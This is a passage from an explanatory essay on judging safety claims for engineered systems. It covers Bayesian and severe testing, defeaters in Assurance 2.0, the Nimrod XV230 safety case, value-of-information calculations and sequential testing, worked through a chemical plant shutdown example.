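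One of Bloomfield and Rushby's calculations multiplies the confidence in all the supporting claims. If a claim rests on four others, each with 99% confidence, the result is 96%. If each of those four rests on four more, and so on, with 99% confidence in each claim at the bottom, confidence in the top claim is 85% with two levels of support, 52% with three and 7% with four. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they no longer recommend this calculation for general use. Their new method uses different formulas for different kinds of support. For example, confidence may rise when testing and code analysis support the same claim, because one may eliminate concerns that the other misses.

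They argue that Graydon and Holloway's examples do not undermine the new method. With the incomplete list of hazards, its formula would give 0.009% confidence instead of 86.404%. In any case, assessors would already have rejected the argument as unsound.

This answers the counterexamples, but it is not enough to defend Jeffrey's position, because assessors who use the method accept the supporting claims before they calculate any probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby also allow them to lower some thresholds for evidence when a component poses less risk. The harm from a mistake can therefore affect what the assessors accept at the start, as Rudner would expect.

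The inputs also depend on judgement. Graydon describes a panel of twelve experts who estimated the reliability of the same system and revised their estimates after considering one another's views. Three doubters gave it a very high failure rate, and the average estimates of the other nine seemed to differ by a factor of 100 to 1,000. A regulator who consulted only one of these experts would not have known how much the others disagreed.

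Verbal reports can mislead too. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, when American decision-makers interpreted "fair chance" differently. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, however, engineers worried about how cold weather would affect its rubber seals, while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty. A report that gives both a figure and the reasons for doubting it could make either mistake less likely.

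### What the assessor can leave to the regulator

In the division of labour Graydon describes, an analyst estimates how much confidence a safety case justifies. The analyst, or someone who knows the findings, then makes a decision that allows for the consequences of being wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2022 proposal gives the evaluators a larger role. They finish with a "sentencing statement" that includes their decision on whether to put the system into use.

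One reason to separate the roles is to avoid counting the same harm twice. Suppose the evidence justifies 95% confidence in the shutdown system and the acceptance threshold is 91%. An assessor who worries about an explosion might report 90% instead. The regulator would then reject the claim, although the threshold already allowed for the harm from an explosion. The regulator could not correct the mistake without knowing that the assessor had lowered the figure.

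Another reason is democratic. Bright (2017), in *Du Bois' Democratic Defence of the Value Free Ideal*, explains that the American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois based his defence of value-free science on its place in a democracy. For the chemical plant, voters can hold a government responsible for the risks its regulator permits, but they can hardly do so if an inspection company's engineer has settled the matter by choosing a cautious model.

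But the assessor cannot produce a figure without making choices. The confidence that a passed test justifies depends on the share of comparable claims that are true, so the assessor has to decide which claims are comparable. Bishop and colleagues' bound also requires the assessor to choose a worst case. With 95% confidence in the claim about the shutdown system, the bound is 1.45 failures in 1,000 demands if the worst case is one failure in 100, but about 51 in 1,000 if the assessor cannot rule out failure on every demand. An assessor who claims to be certain that the failure rate is no higher than one in 100 has used some threshold to accept that hypothesis.

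The assessor can make such choices visible by repeating the calculation with other reasonable models, data and worst cases. If the regulator would make the same decision every time, it matters little whose values influenced the original choice. If one choice would reverse the decision, the assessor can explain that choice and leave it to the regulator.

An assessor can also say what follows from different values without endorsing any of them. If the assessor is 95% confident that a claim is true, for example, accepting it is better as long as a wrong acceptance is less than 19 times as bad as a wrong rejection. This fits Henschen's view that scientists should accept hypotheses only hypothetically, if at all. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, similarly recommends that advisers identify social values as separate premises and offer several sets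 of policies that serve different goals.

The assessor must still decide which alternatives are reasonable enough to include, so Rudner is right that an assessor cannot write a useful report without accepting something. But Jeffrey is right that the assessor need not decide whether the plant should open, and the regulator can make most of the value judgements.

### Whether higher stakes change what people know

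Rudner's argument is about accepting hypotheses, whereas some philosophers claim that higher stakes can change whether a person knows something or is justified in believing it. Jason Stanley defends this view of knowledge in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005). In one of his examples, a woman remembers that her bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. She seems to know that it will be open this Saturday if it doesn't matter when she deposits her pay, but she seems not to know this if she has a vital bill to pay before Monday, although her evidence is the same.

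Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath reach a similar conclusion by linking knowledge and justified belief to action. Roughly, they hold that a person knows something only if their evidence is strong enough to make acting on it rational.

The bank example has a close equivalent in a chemical plant. Suppose an engineer saw a valve close properly two weeks ago, and the valve still works. She is about to run water through the pipes to clean them, and if the valve sticks, the floor will get wet. It seems natural to say she knows the valve works. An engineer at another plant has the same evidence about an identical valve, but she is about to start a dangerous reaction. She would probably say that she does not know whether the valve works and needs to check.

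On Stanley's view, the first engineer may know that the valve works while the second does not. A simpler explanation is that they have the same knowledge, but the second needs more confidence before she acts. Suppose both are 99% confident. If a wrong acceptance is ten times as bad as a wrong rejection at the first plant and 1,000 times as bad at the second, accepting the claim requires about 91% confidence at the first and 99.9% at the second. The second engineer should therefore check the valve, whether or not she already knows that it works.

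Stanley's view also has the odd consequence that the second engineer could come to know that the valve works by draining the dangerous chemical from the plant, without looking at the valve. A supporter might reply that it sounds just as odd to say, "I know the valve works, but I must check whether it does," but people do sometimes check what they know. For example, a pilot who watched the ground crew fill the tanks still reads the fuel gauge before take-off.

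Both sides can agree that the second engineer should check, so a regulator does not have to settle the dispute, but it matters more for how assessors write their reports. If Stanley is right, the sentence "We know that the valve works" could be true in a report for one plant and false in a report for the other, even though the evidence is identical. The sentence "The evidence justifies 99% confidence" would be true in both reports or false in both. Someone can agree with Rudner that higher stakes call for more evidence without agreeing with Stanley about knowledge.

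Haugen writes that there is no universal threshold of uncertainty at which people accept a proposition, and that the threshold depends partly on the real or perceived risk of accepting or rejecting it. This is close to Rudner's view, although Haugen is describing how people change their beliefs and does not say whether the stakes affect what they know.

Haugen also wants to minimise influences on belief that have nothing to do with how well the evidence justifies it. Taken literally, this would stop the stakes from influencing belief, yet he says that higher risks require stronger knowledge. The two positions are consistent if the assessor judges the strength of the justification without considering the stakes, and the decision-maker uses the stakes to set the strength required.

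## Why confidence in safety requires a search for danger

Haugen describes two ways to better justify believing a safety claim. Assessors can collect more reasons to think the claim is true, or they can look hard for reasons to think it is false and find none. Sometimes, he adds, only the search for contrary evidence is possible.

His example is the claim that a program has no bugs, which a single wrong answer would disprove. A tester can only try to make the program fail, and may grow more confident with each unsuccessful attempt. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Even after a million right answers, the next input may produce a wrong one.

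The remark has exceptions. If a device responds only to 16 switches and has no memory, a tester can try all 65,536 combinations. But a program that reads two 64-bit numbers has over 300 trillion trillion trillion possible inputs. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that such a program matches its specification for every input, but they can't prove that the specification is the right one. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who warned that mathematics cannot settle whether a specification "actually does something useful".

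Dijkstra's remark is also about proof, whereas a regulator usually needs only enough confidence. The claim for the chemical plant's shutdown system allows up to one failure in 1,000 demands, so a single failure would not refute it and a long run of successes can support it. A success supports the claim more strongly if an unsafe system would probably have failed the same test.

### What an unsafe system would have done

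Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that the shutdown system is safe and can choose between two tests. The lenient test makes the cooling fail slowly while everything else stays normal. Safe systems pass it 95% of the time and unsafe ones 90%. The searching test uses the combinations of pressure and temperature that are most likely to cause software errors. Safe systems still pass 95% of the time, but unsafe ones pass only 10%.

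Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the assessor's confidence after a pass:

P(safe after a pass) = P(safe) × P(pass if safe) / [P(safe) × P(pass if safe) + P(unsafe) × P(pass if unsafe)]

For the lenient test, this is 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.18), or about 81%. For the searching test, it is 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.02), or about 97%.

| | Lenient test | Searching test |
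|---|---|---|
| Safe systems that pass | 95% | 95% |
| Unsafe systems that pass | 90% | 10% |
| Confidence after a pass | 81% | 97% |
| Confidence after a failure | 67% | 18% |

Safe systems do equally well in both tests, so an assessor who asks only whether a safe system would produce the result cannot tell the tests apart. Raising confidence as much as one pass in the searching test would take 42 passes in the lenient test. Even 42 would be enough only if the results were independent, but a system that copes with one slow cooling failure will probably cope with the next 41, whether or not it is safe.

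The searching test can also lower confidence a great deal. Before running it, the assessor should expect a pass with 78% probability and a failure with 22%. The average of the two resulting levels of confidence, weighted by these probabilities, is 80%, which is where the assessor began. Nobody can therefore design an honest test that is certain to raise confidence. An exercise that would end in a verdict of "safe" whatever the system was like provides no evidence of safety.

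Boeing's simulator sessions for the 737 MAX were lenient because they left out the alarms, so pilots were likely to cope in the simulator even if they would not cope in the aircraft.

### Severe testing

The philosopher Deborah Mayo reaches a similar conclusion without using Bayes' rule. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she argues that data are good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. An unsafe system would fail the lenient test 10% of the time and the searching test 90% of the time. Only the searching test is therefore severe, and passing the lenient test is not good evidence that a system is safe.

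The no-failure test of 4,603 demands is also severe, but only if the test rig produces the demands that cause trouble at the plant. If it does, the test has a 99% chance of exposing a system that only just exceeds the limit.

Mayo uses severity to measure how well a test has probed a claim and, unlike users of Bayes' rule, does not turn the result into a probability that the claim is true. The assessor therefore doesn't have to choose a starting probability such as 80%, which may be little more than a guess. But if 99% of the systems that manufacturers submit are bad, most of those that pass the no-failure test will be bad too, even though the test is just as severe. A regulator who wants to compare confidence with an acceptance threshold also needs an estimate of the base rate. Without one, the regulator can still use severity to choose between tests.

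### Eliminating reasons for doubt

To test a safety claim rigorously, assessors need to know how it could be false. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) propose a method based on eliminative induction, the idea that people become justified in believing a claim by eliminating the reasons to doubt it. The English philosopher Francis Bacon suggested eliminative induction in 1620 as a way to establish scientific theories.

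Goodenough and colleagues call a reason for doubt a defeater. Their shorter paper, *Eliminative Induction* (2013), applies the method to the keypad of a medical device. The claim is that the markings on the keys are unambiguous. The evidence is an expert review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors.

| Type of defeater | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Users made errors because they misread the keys. |
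| Undermining | The evidence | The experts reviewed an old version of the keypad. |
| Undercutting | The step from the evidence to the claim | The logs are accurate, but they cover too few trials to reveal every ambiguity. |

The assessor starts by asking what would show the claim to be false. It would be false if users misread, but the clean logs seem to rule that out. The assessor then questions the logs. They may be inaccurate or cover too few trials, and the users or conditions may have been unusual. Each new doubt needs its own evidence, and the process continues until the remaining statements are too obvious to seriously question.

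In the example, the assessor eliminates four of the six most specific doubts but has no evidence that the users and conditions were typical. Goodenough and colleagues write the result as 4|6 and call it a Baconian probability. It means only that two of the doubts somebody has thought of are still open, not that the claim has a 67% chance of being true.

They also write that a successful test matters only because of the doubts it eliminates. This fits the calculation with Bayes' rule, in which a pass is weak evidence of safety unless an unsafe system would probably have failed.

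The number of doubts eliminated is a poor measure of confidence. In one of Goodenough and colleagues' examples, a program has four blocks of code, and a single test runs three of them successfully. If the assessor lists one doubt for each block, the test eliminates three of four doubts. If the assessor lists one doubt for each of the two routes through the program, the same test eliminates one of two. One doubt remains either way, and the program is equally safe.

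The count also gives every doubt the same weight. Suppose each block has a one in 1,000 chance of containing an error that makes it fail every time it runs. The program then has a 99.6% chance of being free of such errors before the test and 99.9% afterwards. Goodenough and colleagues reply that counting gives more insight into why confidence should grow, but acknowledge that the count would have to allow for some defeaters being more likely or more important than others. The list of unresolved doubts is more useful to a regulator than the ratio.

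If a defeater turns out to be true, the developer can repair the system or narrow the claim. For example, if a system sometimes fails in the cold, the developer can claim only that it is reliable above freezing. The narrower claim may well be true, but it protects people only if someone keeps them from using the system below freezing.

In 2012, Goodenough and colleagues wrote that much work remained to show that their method was useful in practice. Engineers have since applied it to real systems, including the equipment that protects CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. BlackBerry QNX, which sells an operating system for safety-critical products, used it for a certification in 2018 and judged that it made the assurance case "more honest". Auditors had also accepted the company's earlier cases, which used other methods, so their approval does not show which method finds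 more faults.

### Defeaters in Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, is to argue that the system is safe and then attack that argument. Anyone with a doubt attaches it to the relevant part of the argument. The doubt may at first be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here", but somebody must later investigate it and record the result.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives rules for how a doubt, called a defeater, affects the rest of an argument. Each claim is true, false or unsupported. If a defeater is true, or if nobody has investigated it, the claim it challenges becomes unsupported, and so does every claim that relies on it, up to the top claim. If somebody refutes the defeater, the argument stands as before. A true defeater usually does not make the claim false, because a bad argument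 can have a true conclusion.

They illustrate the rules with a newly installed electric light. The electrician argues that the light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all in order. A critic objects that any of these parts might work now and fail soon. The electrician shows that the bulb is a long-life LED, which removes the doubt about the bulb but not about the switch and the wiring. The claim that the light is in order is therefore unsupported, and the electrician has learned that it should have covered the future as well as the present.

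Eliminative argument is a special case of this scheme. The assessor attaches the exact opposite of a claim, such as "the light is faulty", and tries to refute every way it could be true. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to build most of an argument positively, but they recommend contrary arguments to protect against complacency.

They also judge each piece of evidence with confirmation measures, which compare probabilities to show how strongly the evidence supports a claim. One measure, by the British statistician I. J. Good, divides the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false, then takes the logarithm of the result. Zero means the evidence is irrelevant, and a negative value means it counts against the claim. With logarithms to base 10, a pass in the lenient test scores 0.02 and a pass in the searching test scores 0.98. Even without numbers,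 an assessor can expose a weak test by asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false.

Probability theory also gives a reason to seek varied evidence. A second piece of evidence multiplies confidence in a claim by the probability of that evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability overall, both given the first piece. After 1,000 successful demands on a test rig, another 1,000 successes are expected, so the two probabilities are nearly equal and confidence hardly increases. An analysis of the code that finds no faults may add more, because it could have revealed faults that the rig cannot.

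Bloomfield and Rushby give a wartime example of evidence that seemed to support the wrong claim. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where extra armour would save the most aircraft. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, so the fuselage seemed to need the armour. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that planes with heavy engine damage had not come back, so their damage was missing from the figures, and he advised armouring the engines.

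### The Nimrod safety case

The Royal Air Force was also too reassured by aircraft that had returned safely. On 2 September 2006, one of its Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. According to Army Technology, leaking fuel had ignited on a hot air pipe in the same compartment.

The Nimrod had a recent safety case that had taken nearly four years to produce and cost over £400,000, according to a passage from *The Nimrod Review* (2009) quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The review was the report of an official inquiry by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that the work was undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

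A long record of safe flights is evidence of safety, but it may be weaker than it looks. Suppose a fault would cause a fatal fire in a fleet about once every 30 years. The fleet would still have a 37% chance of going 30 years without one. An assessor who was 80% confident that there was no such fault should be about 92% confident after 30 years without a fire, which leaves an 8% chance of a fault that could kill everyone on board.

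The Nimrod had also changed. The review's executive summary, which Parallel Project Training reprints in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the fire risks to the hot air duct and to an in-flight refuelling modification. Flights made before the modification did not show that the modified aircraft was safe.

The engineers had listed the danger. The summary reports that they left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire hazard that destroyed XV230. George Baber, who led the project team, said that an explosion in the compartment had been graded "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, an open hazard on this scale would have left the claim that the aircraft was safe unsupported. Instead, as Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and Safety Cases*, the work produced a large amount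 of paper stating that the aircraft was safe.

An exercise like this resembles the lenient test. If people who already believe an aircraft is safe would approve it 95% of the time when it is safe and 90% of the time when it is not, four years of their work should raise an outsider's confidence only from 80% to 81%. Their starting belief may have been reasonable, but they were wrong to use it as a reason not to investigate and then to present their conclusion as new support for it.

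Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. This is plausible, since the danger was already listed and a fuel leak beside a hot pipe is an obvious hazard. He also recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" to remind engineers that their job is to find and manage risks, but a new name alone would not make anyone close an open hazard.

### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and to neglect evidence against it. Peter Wason demonstrated something like it in a 1960 experiment. He told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three. Many suspected a rule such as "numbers that go up by two" and mostly proposed sets that fitted it, such as 8, 10, 12. The real rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so these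 sets also fitted it and could not show the students their mistake. Only six students gave the right rule at their first attempt.

Safety engineers may be at greater risk of this bias, because their employers want to sell the system and their task is often to show that it is safe. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, notes that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases for encouraging it. He adds that writing the case after the design is complete makes the bias worse, because the pressure to show that the system is safe is strongest then.

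Hawkins's remedy is to make engineers challenge the argument after each step. In his example of an insulin pump, they first propose that the pump is safe if they have dealt with three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. Before developing the argument for any of these, they must look for reasons the proposal might be wrong, such as a missing hazard. Checking each claim as they go gives them a chance to change the design while changes are still easy to make.

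There is little evidence that such methods work. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call confirmation bias a credible objection to safety cases, but report that there is very little research on whether safety cases as a whole make systems safer. The main study of their effectiveness relied on earlier publications and interviews with people who use them. A proper comparison is difficult because few companies would pay to do the same safety work twice by different methods, and the results might not apply to other kinds of systems.

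Wason tested students with a number puzzle, and the Nimrod is a single case, studied because it ended in disaster. Neither can show how often bias leads engineers to accept a false safety claim, or how many of those errors a list of defeaters would prevent. The argument from Bayes' rule is stronger, because it shows that passing a lenient test is weak evidence of safety even if the people who run the test are unbiased. It is still uncertain whether telling engineers to look for defeaters helps them find more real dangers or only adds paperwork.

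### Doubts need testing too

A search for danger can also lead a regulator to reject a true claim. In the example with two tests, a system that fails the searching test still has an 18% chance of being safe. More tests bring more false alarms. If each of ten independent checks wrongly fails 5% of safe systems, about 40% of safe systems will fail at least one check. A regulator who rejected every system that failed a check would therefore reject many safe ones.

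Bloomfield and colleagues therefore let assessors challenge a defeater in the same way as any other claim. Suppose an inspector suspects that the shutdown system's test rig cannot produce the dangerous pressure pattern. The manufacturer needs evidence to rebut this, such as a comparison of the rig's recordings with several years of records from the plant. If the pattern appears in both, the inspector's doubt is false. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend recording the doubt and the answer so that a later assessor with the same worry does not have to start again.

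Until somebody does this work, the inspector's doubt leaves the claim unsupported, which means neither accepting nor rejecting it. That fairly describes the evidence, but if the plant cannot open without an accepted claim, the effect is the same as rejection. The rule gives critics considerable power, because a doubt raised in a minute may take months to answer. It also protects the public from developers who would rather ignore awkward questions. A reasonable compromise is to ask critics to explain how their doubt, if true, would affect the claim, and to investigate first the doubts that point to the greatest potential harm.

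Assessors should hold favourable and unfavourable evidence to a similar standard. An assessor who examines every favourable test for flaws but accepts every report of a failure is biased against the system. A reported failure might come from a broken sensor on the test rig or from an earlier version of the software.

### When the search can stop

Somebody can always think of another doubt. Goodenough and colleagues accept this, and would stop looking when further doubts are no longer credible. Bloomfield and Rushby set a stricter condition, which they call indefeasible confidence. The argument must be so compelling, and the assessors must have considered objections so thoroughly, that the assessors are confident no remaining doubt would change the decision.

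Assessors may leave a doubt unresolved if the chance that they have misjudged it, combined with the worst harm that could follow, is small enough. They must also consider how the doubts add up. For example, an automatic tool that checks software may produce warnings that a person has to judge. If each judgement has a one in 1,000 chance of missing a dangerous fault, ten judgements give about a 1% chance of missing at least one, and 100 give nearly 10%.

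One objection to indefeasible confidence is that nobody can know what future evidence will show. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that the standard is very demanding, that hazard analysis can never be perfect, and that people may be less than fully sure even of an argument they judge indefeasible. In practice, then, "indefeasible" means that competent people have searched thoroughly and do not expect a surprise. This is a sensible standard, but the word suggests something stronger. A regulator who took it literally and demanded an argument that no discovery could overturn would reject every true claim about a real system.

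A more serious problem is that the people who conducted the search may also judge whether it was thorough. Engineers who already believed that the Nimrod was safe could sincerely have said that no credible doubt remained. To guard against this, Bloomfield and Rushby propose examining the case from several angles and recording the doubts, so that outsiders can see which ones the developers considered.

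A regulator could also check how thorough the search was by asking two teams to look for defeaters separately. Suppose each team finds 20, ten of which the other team also finds. Each team has then found half of the other's defeaters, which suggests that it finds about half of all there are. The total would be about 40, of which the teams together have found 30, so about ten remain. If the teams had 19 in common, the estimated total would be about 21, and almost none would remain. The estimate of what remains would be too low if both teams tend to miss the same kinds of danger, as they might if they trained at the same company, so the teams should have different backgrounds.

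## When to gather more evidence, wait or accept with limits

Searching for danger costs money and delays a system that may already be safe. Before ordering a test, a regulator can estimate how much the result would improve the decision. This improvement, called the value of information, is the reduction in expected loss if the regulator makes the best choice after each possible result. A test is worth running if its value exceeds its cost.

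### What a test is worth

Suppose again that an assessor is 80% confident in the chemical plant's shutdown system, that a wrong acceptance causes a loss of 100 and that a wrong rejection causes a loss of 10. The acceptance threshold is 91%. Without more evidence, accepting the system has an expected loss of 20 and rejecting it has an expected loss of 8, so the regulator should reject it.

The lenient test, which 90% of unsafe systems pass, would move the assessor's confidence to 81% after a pass and 67% after a failure. Both figures are below the threshold, so the regulator would reject the system either way and would gain nothing from the test, even if it were free.

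Only 10% of unsafe systems pass the searching test. Confidence that the system is safe would be 97% if it passed and 18% if it failed, so the regulator would accept it after a pass and reject it after a failure. There is a 2% chance that the system is unsafe but passes, with a loss of 100, and a 4% chance that it is safe but fails, with a loss of 10. The expected loss is 2 + 0.4 = 2.4. Without the test it was 8, so the test is worth 5.6.

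The drawbacks of a test include the delay it causes. If each month of waiting causes the owner of a safe system one unit of loss, the thorough test is worthwhile only if it takes less than about seven months.

### Whether costly rejections call for more evidence

Haugen writes that people want less uncertainty as the risk from accepting a false claim grows and, less obviously, as the risk from rejecting a true one grows. We can test this with the example, using the table, where only the loss from a wrong rejection changes.

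| Cost of a wrong rejection | Best choice without the test | Expected loss without the test | Expected loss with the searching test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Reject | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 | Reject | 8 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 25 | Either | 20 | 3 | 17 |
| 100 | Accept | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| 450 | Accept | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Haugen's claim holds until the cost of a wrong rejection reaches 25. From that point, accepting without the test is the better choice. The test fails 5% of safe systems, so using it creates a risk of wrong rejection for a regulator who would otherwise accept. When the cost reaches 450, the regulator should accept even a system that fails, so the test result no longer affects the decision.

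The half of the claim that Haugen treats as obvious has the same limit. If the loss from a wrong rejection is 10 and the loss from a wrong acceptance rises from 100 to 200, the value of the searching test falls from 5.6 to 3.6. The value falls because the regulator would have rejected the system without the test, and an unsafe system that passes it now does twice the damage.

A perfect test would never lose value in this way, so Haugen is right about the value of knowing the truth. Real tests sometimes give wrong results, and they are most useful when the decision is close and either error would have serious consequences.

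### Deciding after each result

A regulator can also decide after each result whether to continue testing. Suppose the searching test can be repeated with independent results. After one pass, a second test is worth 1.8. If the system passes that too, confidence is 99.7%, and a failure in a third test would only lower it to 95%. The regulator would still accept the system, so the third test is worth nothing.

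After a failure in the first test, a single further test is also worth nothing, because a pass would raise confidence only to 68%, which is too low for acceptance. But two passes would raise it to 95%, which is enough. The option of running up to two more tests is therefore worth about 0.8, and a regulator who looks only one test ahead would stop too early.

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a general method for deciding when to stop testing, called the sequential test. The tester first chooses an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one. After each observation, the tester compares how probable the results so far would be under each rate, and uses the comparison to decide whether to accept the claim, reject it or continue testing.

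For example, the regulator might want to distinguish a shutdown system that fails once in 10,000 demands from one that fails once in 1,000, with at most about a 1% chance of each error. The regulator accepts the system when the results are 99 times as probable for the good system as for the bad one, and rejects it when they are 99 times as probable for the bad one. The regulator therefore accepts the system after about 5,100 demands if there are no failures, and each failure adds about 2,600 demands. The regulator rejects the system if a third failure occurs within the first 2,600 demands, or a fourth within the first 5,100.

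On average, the test takes about 6,800 demands for the good system and 4,000 for the bad one. The fixed test with similar error rates needs 11,600 demands before the regulator can accept a system. However, a system with a failure rate between those two can take longer, because its results can stay between the accept and reject limits for a long time. One that fails once in 2,600 demands would need about 13,000 on average. The tester must also set the limits in advance, since a manufacturer who stops whenever the results look good will get too many bad systems accepted.

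"Continue" resembles Kaivanto's advice to wait and monitor when a study could still change the decision. Both require someone to decide what happens to the system in the meantime.

### When more work stops paying

Much assurance work, such as reviewing software or looking for missing hazards, has no known error rates. A company can instead compare the cost of each further week of work with what it achieves. If reviewers find twelve faults in the first week, six in the second and three in the third, the company might stop when it expects the next week to reveal too few faults to be worth the reviewers' time.

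This is a reasonable rule for improving a system, but it cannot show that the system is safe enough. The reviewers may have found nearly all the faults, or only the kinds that their method can find. A company therefore needs a second rule, which is to test the finished system until the results support the required failure rate with the required confidence. It should stop only when both rules are met.

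The company should also keep the final test demands separate from those its engineers used to find and repair faults. A system that has been repeatedly repaired to handle one set of demands may do worse on new ones.

### Treating a claim as uncertain

Sometimes the work stops before the evidence can settle the claim. Hafver and colleagues give formal rules for withholding judgement. An assessor marks a claim as true or false only if the evidence points consistently one way, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trustworthy, the method is sound and somebody has looked for evidence against the claim. Otherwise the claim is uncertain. The assessor may still treat it as an assumption if someone can enforce it, or can detect when it stops being true and respond.

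One rule for combining claims separates the support for a conclusion from the justification for relying on that support. If the justification is true, the conclusion is true, false or uncertain, depending on its support. If the justification is false or uncertain, the conclusion is uncertain regardless of its support.

Hafver and colleagues illustrate this with a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. The claim is that it finds cracks as well as an expert who inspects the structure in person. In the example, the tool matches experts who examine the same photographs, but experts might find more cracks in person, so the claim remains uncertain despite the good test result.

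The rule also protects against rejecting a claim too soon. If the tool had done worse than the experts on the photographs, the claim would still be uncertain, because results on photographs might be a poor guide to results in in-person inspections.

However, Hafver and colleagues also argue that nobody should accept an argument while any uncertainty remains. This rule makes assessors more likely to reject true safety claims. Suppose a true safety claim depends on 20 smaller claims, all true, and the assessors have a 95% chance of gathering strong enough knowledge about each one. If these chances are independent, the assessors will establish all 20 only 36% of the time. A regulator who followed the rule would reject nearly two-thirds of such systems.

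Calling the claim uncertain also hides how close the decision is, and it does not reduce the expected loss from rejecting the system. After a pass in the searching test, with 97% confidence, that loss is 9.7, compared with 2.6 for accepting the system.

Hafver and colleagues could reply that labelling a claim uncertain helps assessors see where to do more work, and that some doubts can become conditions of use. They also warn that a probability may look more precise than the knowledge behind it allows. These are good reasons to record that a claim is uncertain, but a regulator still needs to compare the consequences of the available choices. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested their method on real cases.

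### Operating under limits

A regulator may be able to accept a system with limits instead of fully accepting or rejecting it. The owner of the chemical plant could run the new shutdown system alongside the old one, keep less of the chemical on site, or install the new system at one plant before installing it at others.

Suppose such limits reduce the loss caused by a wrong acceptance from 100 to 20 but make a safe system less useful, a loss of 3. With 80% confidence that the system is safe, the expected loss is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 3, or 6.4. This is less than the loss of 8 from rejection, even before counting what the regulator learns from operation.

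Conservative Bayesian inference is a cautious way to use that experience. An assessor can rarely justify one exact set of starting beliefs about a failure rate. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) therefore consider a collection of such sets and find the one that gives the most pessimistic prediction.

Bishop and colleagues use this approach to update their two-term bound on the risk of the next demand. Suppose an assessor is initially 80% confident that a system has at most one accident per 100,000 demands, and sets no limit on how high the accident rate could be otherwise. The system then completes many demands without an accident. A very unsafe system would probably have had one by then, and a very safe one adds little risk, so the most worrying possibility is a system that has about one accident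 in as many demands as it has already survived.

Bishop and colleagues calculate that 1,000 accident-free demands lower the bound to about one in 10,000. The same method gives the other figures in this table.

| Accident-free demands | Bound on the chance of an accident at the next demand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 5 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,600 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 54,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 92,000 |

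The early demands reduce the bound most, but it never quite reaches the claimed figure.

One objection to learning from operation is that it exposes people to danger. Under the assessor's initial beliefs, the chance of at least one accident in the first 1,000 demands could be as high as 21%. The first users bear this risk, and later users benefit from the evidence.

Limits on use can reduce the harm done before people discover that a safety claim they accepted is false. A new aircraft can carry cargo before passengers, and monitoring may reveal a fault through near misses. Starting with few copies also limits the damage a bad design does between the first warning and its withdrawal. Suppose a shutdown system fails once in 200 demands, each plant makes one demand a week, and investigators need a month to identify the problem. With 200 plants, about four more failures would occur during that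 month. With ten plants, there would probably be none. But ten plants would also take longer to produce the first warning.

*Confidence bootstrapping* makes this gradual approach more systematic. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains how it links the staged release of driverless vehicles to a cautious estimate of their chance of operating without failure over a set future period.

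Each new stage can change the conditions and make earlier experience less relevant. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example of a vehicle that has handled 200 situations in a new setting without failure. That record alone supports 84.4% confidence in the safety claim. Adding 1,000 successes from the old setting raises the figure only to about 89.9%, and more of them would add little.

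Even in an unchanged setting, demands may resemble one another too closely. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that a very long run of successes can eventually reduce a cautious assessor's confidence in a claim. The run may suggest that the tests keep repeating the same easy conditions, so they provide less evidence about other conditions than their number implies. Confidence does not fall in this way if the assessor has good reason to think that the system may have no faults.

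### How errors come to light

Accepting a claim produces evidence that may later help correct the decision. If the system is unsafe, its owner may eventually see failures or near misses. A rejected system usually produces no such record, so a wrong rejection can go unnoticed indefinitely.

In the earlier example of 1,000 shutdown systems, the no-failure test accepted 505 good systems and two bad ones, and it rejected 295 good ones. If every accepted system faces one demand a week, the regulator will receive reports of failures in service, but no reports of the successful shutdowns that the 295 rejected systems would have made.

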